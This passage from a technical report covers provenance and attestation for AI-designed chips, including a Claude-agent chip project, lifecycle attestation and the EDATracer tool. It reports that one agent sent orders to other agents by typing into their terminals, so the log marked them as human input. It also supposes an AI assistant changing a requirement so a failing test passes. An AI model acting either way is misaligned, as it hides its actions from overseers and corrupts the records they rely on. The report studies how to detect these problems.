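where ⊕ gives 1 if the two results differ. A program called a SAT solver then searches for an input *x* with *d*(*x*) = 1. If it proves that there is none, for any register or output, the two circuits behave identically. This ties the whole netlist to the whole RTL, though it doesn't show which author is responsible for which gate. Provenance by file is therefore much easier to establish than provenance by gate.

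Outsiders cannot inspect commercial tools and need a licence to repeat a run. The design data is usually secret too, and Chen and colleagues report that engineers have trouble extracting it from design databases. A company could run the closed tool in a confidential virtual machine to produce evidence linking the hashes of the tool, script and RTL to the hash of the netlist without revealing the design. The verifier would still have to trust the tool's vendor or run an independent equivalence check.

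### 288 flip-flops with a known origin

*AI with Authority, from Application to Silicon* (Hickey, 2026) describes an AI-designed chip in unusual detail. One researcher directed a group of Claude agents, which produced proofs, a compiler and a chip design in five weeks. The chip has a small RISC-V processor alongside units that multiply numbers and add up the results. Hickey submitted the design to Tiny Tapeout, a service that puts many small designs on one shared chip.

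The circuit code has two origins. A program generated the arithmetic units, and the circuits that read out their results, from models that the proof checker Lean had verified. Agents wrote the rest as ordinary RTL without a proof of that kind. For the version submitted on 10 August 2026, Hickey counts the flip-flops from each origin at two stages:

| Stage | From machine-checked Lean artifacts | From agent-written RTL | Total |
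|---|---|---|---|
| RTL | 352 (36.4%) | 614 | 966 |
| Final layout | 288 (31.9%) | 614 | 902 |

The difference of 64 comes from a fourth arithmetic unit that was deliberately left switched off in the design. Synthesis removed it because it could not affect any output. Both percentages are correct, but a record that gives either one has to name the stage it applies to.

Hickey traced the 288 flip-flops into the layout using what the paper calls a structural join, which links flip-flops in the layout to the blocks they came from. The join found all 288 by name and assigned none to the wrong block. The generated blocks had kept their names through synthesis, and registers are the parts most likely to keep their names.

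The same approach works less well for ordinary gates. In a revised version of the layout, only 1,443 of 11,212 logic cells (gates, flip-flops and buffers) still had names showing which block they belonged to. Hickey counts these as generated from Lean. Another 2,611 are repairs that the layout tool inserted to fix timing and signal strength, and 214 distribute the clock. The remaining 6,944 count as agent-written. This method would also count a generated gate as agent-written if it had lost its name, so the generated share of 12.9% is probably a minimum.

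Hickey calls the revised version the shipped design. It has 1,468 flip-flops, of which 288 are in the named blocks. That is 19.6%, but Hickey doesn't report this ratio because nobody had rerun the structural join, which checks for misattributed flip-flops, on the new layout. Until someone does, the grouping depends on names alone. The older figure of 31.9% doesn't apply to the new design either, because the total number of flip-flops has grown by more than half.

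The Lean proofs cover only the step from the specification to the generated circuit. SAT-based checks then compare that circuit with the Verilog that the tools read, and the Verilog with the netlist. No general program exists to import Verilog into Lean, so Lean cannot check these later steps, and a verifier must also trust the SAT tools. Three agents each built a separate checker for the chain, and the checkers' results differed twice before the agents reconciled them.

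According to the chip's public datasheet, Hickey's *Neural dataflow fabric*, the proofs do not cover the circuit that sequences the calculation, the connections to the pins or the logic that joins the blocks. A serious bug in the unproved part could make the processor repeat a completed memory write if a synchronisation pulse arrived at the wrong moment. This happened at 20 of 121 tested pulse timings before the repair and at none afterwards.

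The repair went into another submission in September, which replaced the one described in the paper as shipped. It added only one flip-flop, but all the sign-off figures in the datasheet changed. Three wires now drove more inputs than the design limit allowed. The project had agreed to accept at most one such wire, but then raised its own limit to three. The datasheet records that the person in charge had approved the submission but had never seen the question about the limit. A sign-off record should contain this kind of detail, though few companies would publish it.

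Open tools let Hickey check some of this by rerunning the sign-off of the August version. The rerun produced the same values as Tiny Tapeout's for all 320 measurements that the two runs shared.

Even this careful account has gaps in its provenance. The paper states that no human wrote any RTL, while the datasheet describes the connecting logic as "hand-written RTL". "Hand-written" probably means that no program generated this logic from Lean, but a reader cannot be sure. The paper also identifies the agents only as Claude-family models and leaves the list of versions for later.

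The log of human instructions was also unreliable. One agent sent orders to others by typing into their terminals, and the log marked these as human input. Hickey compared the log with the sending agent's transcripts and found 11 hours and 50 minutes of such traffic in under five days. An approval should therefore carry a signature from a key that the agents cannot use, such as one on a separate device that requires a button press.

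As of August, the factory had not yet made the chip, and delivery was expected in May 2027. The provenance chain so far ends at the layout file.

### Lifecycle attestation and EDATracer

Hickey assembled much of this record by hand. Two research projects aim to make such work more systematic, one by measuring files as the design proceeds and the other by organising them afterwards.

Petz's *Lifecycle Attestation for a High Assurance, Model-Based Developer Workflow* proposes extending attestation from running machines to the design process. Software measures requirements, system models, build tools and their dependencies, test results and finished programs. A verifier appraises the measurements and decides whether they are sufficient. If an AI assistant changed a requirement to make a failing test pass, the requirement's hash would no longer match its reference value.

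Petz outlines two early implementations, both for software. One turns a system model into a Rust program and checks it against formal properties. The other lets a language model repair Rust files and then appraises the result. The method should also work for chips, since RTL and netlists are files too, but Petz doesn't test this.

Petz's summary describes the records as attestation evidence but doesn't specify whether they are signed with a key. Signing would fit the approach. Petz's earlier paper with Alexander, *An Infrastructure for Faithful Execution of Remote Attestation Protocols* (2020), presents tools for Copland, a language for describing attestation protocols that includes an operation for signing evidence. Until an implementation specifies the signing key and where it is stored, a verifier should treat the records as measurements without a proven source.

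EDATracer's records are merely collected. Tieu, Jana and colleagues (2026), in *EDATracer*, ran a commercial synthesis tool on 2,787 open-source designs and gathered the source code, scripts, logs, netlists and reports. Their software turns these into a graph. Each link has the form

(*u*, *ρ*, *v*)

where *u* and *v* are items such as a netlist and a synthesis run, and *ρ* is the relation between them, such as "generated by". To answer a question, one AI agent works out what information it needs and another retrieves it from the graph.

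With Claude Opus 4.7, EDATracer answered 94.4% of 90 test questions correctly on the first attempt, compared with 81.7% for the coding agent Claude Code using the same model. An engineer could use it to find which script and gate library produced a certain netlist. But no step in building the graph signs anything. If somebody edits a log before EDATracer reads it, the graph will contain the false entry and the agents will cite it as evidence. EDATracer can also misread a file and add a wrong link or omit a real one.

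EDATracer covers only synthesis so far, and Tieu and colleagues plan to add layout and sign-off. The two approaches could work together if the machine that runs each tool signed the log as soon as the tool finished. EDATracer could then index the signed logs, and anyone who doubted an answer could check the signature on the log it came from.

### The root of trust is also a designed chip

A root of trust starts as a specification and goes through the same six steps as any other circuit. If someone secretly inserts a fault into its RTL, or an AI model writes one by mistake, the finished chip can still sign evidence that passes every check. Measuring the chip's software cannot reveal such a fault, because the measurements rely on the faulty hardware.

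Open designs let outsiders examine the early steps. OpenTitan, which Google started and the non-profit lowRISC hosts, is a design for a complete security chip. Caliptra, from AMD, Google, Microsoft and NVIDIA, is a smaller block that a manufacturer builds into a larger processor or GPU. Both projects publish their RTL, tests and much of their firmware. Their public change histories show which account submitted each change, but not necessarily whether an AI model wrote it.

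Neither project can publish everything that ends up in a chip. The factory's gate library is usually secret, and so are some memory and analogue circuits. A manufacturer that uses Caliptra also has to connect it to the rest of the chip, including the fuses that store Caliptra's secret. A buyer can't tell from Caliptra's RTL whether the manufacturer left a way for other circuits to read those fuses.

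The chip receives its identity during manufacture. In Caliptra's case, this works roughly as follows:

1. The manufacturer stores a random secret in the chip's fuses, which nobody can rewrite.
2. Code in read-only memory derives a key pair from the secret and keeps the private key inside the chip.
3. The chip outputs the public key, and the manufacturer signs a certificate for it.

This certificate is at the bottom of the chain that a verifier later follows up to the chip maker. A verifier cannot tell from an open design whether the factory handled the secret properly. An employee might keep a copy of the secret, or sign a certificate for a key that exists only on a laptop. Caliptra partly protects against a copied secret by letting the chip's owner add more random data after delivery. The chip derives a second identity from the secret and the added data, so the factory's copy alone is not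 enough to recreate it. The owner has to certify this identity, and other verifiers have to trust the owner.

| Buyer's question | What the buyer can check |
|---|---|
| Is the published RTL sound? | The buyer can read it, run the tests and repeat any proofs |
| Did the netlist come from that RTL? | An equivalence check can show this, if the manufacturer shares the netlist |
| Does the layout match the netlist? | The sign-off comparison can show this, if the buyer has the layout and the factory's rules |
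| Does the chip match the layout? | Imaging gives partial evidence, and a full inspection destroys the chip |
| Did anyone copy the secret key? | The buyer cannot check this and has to rely on audits of the factory |

Images of a chip rarely settle whether it matches its design. The hardware blog bunniestudios shows a close-up of one chip's memory in which the columns are barely distinguishable and the writer has to infer the number of rows. A picture like that could reveal a missing or extra block of memory, but not a few changed gates. Laboratories can get far more detail by removing a chip's layers and photographing each with an electron microscope. Even then, some changes are very hard to see. In 2013, researchers showed that altering the chemical treatment of a few transistors could weaken a random number generator without changing the shape of any wire or gate.

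A buyer of many chips can take a few apart to inspect them, but this destroys them, so the chips that go into service have not been inspected this way. If somebody altered the layout before manufacture, every chip has the change, so a thorough inspection of one could find it. If somebody instead swapped 1% of the chips on the way to the customer, a random sample of ten would include none of the swapped chips about 90% of the time.
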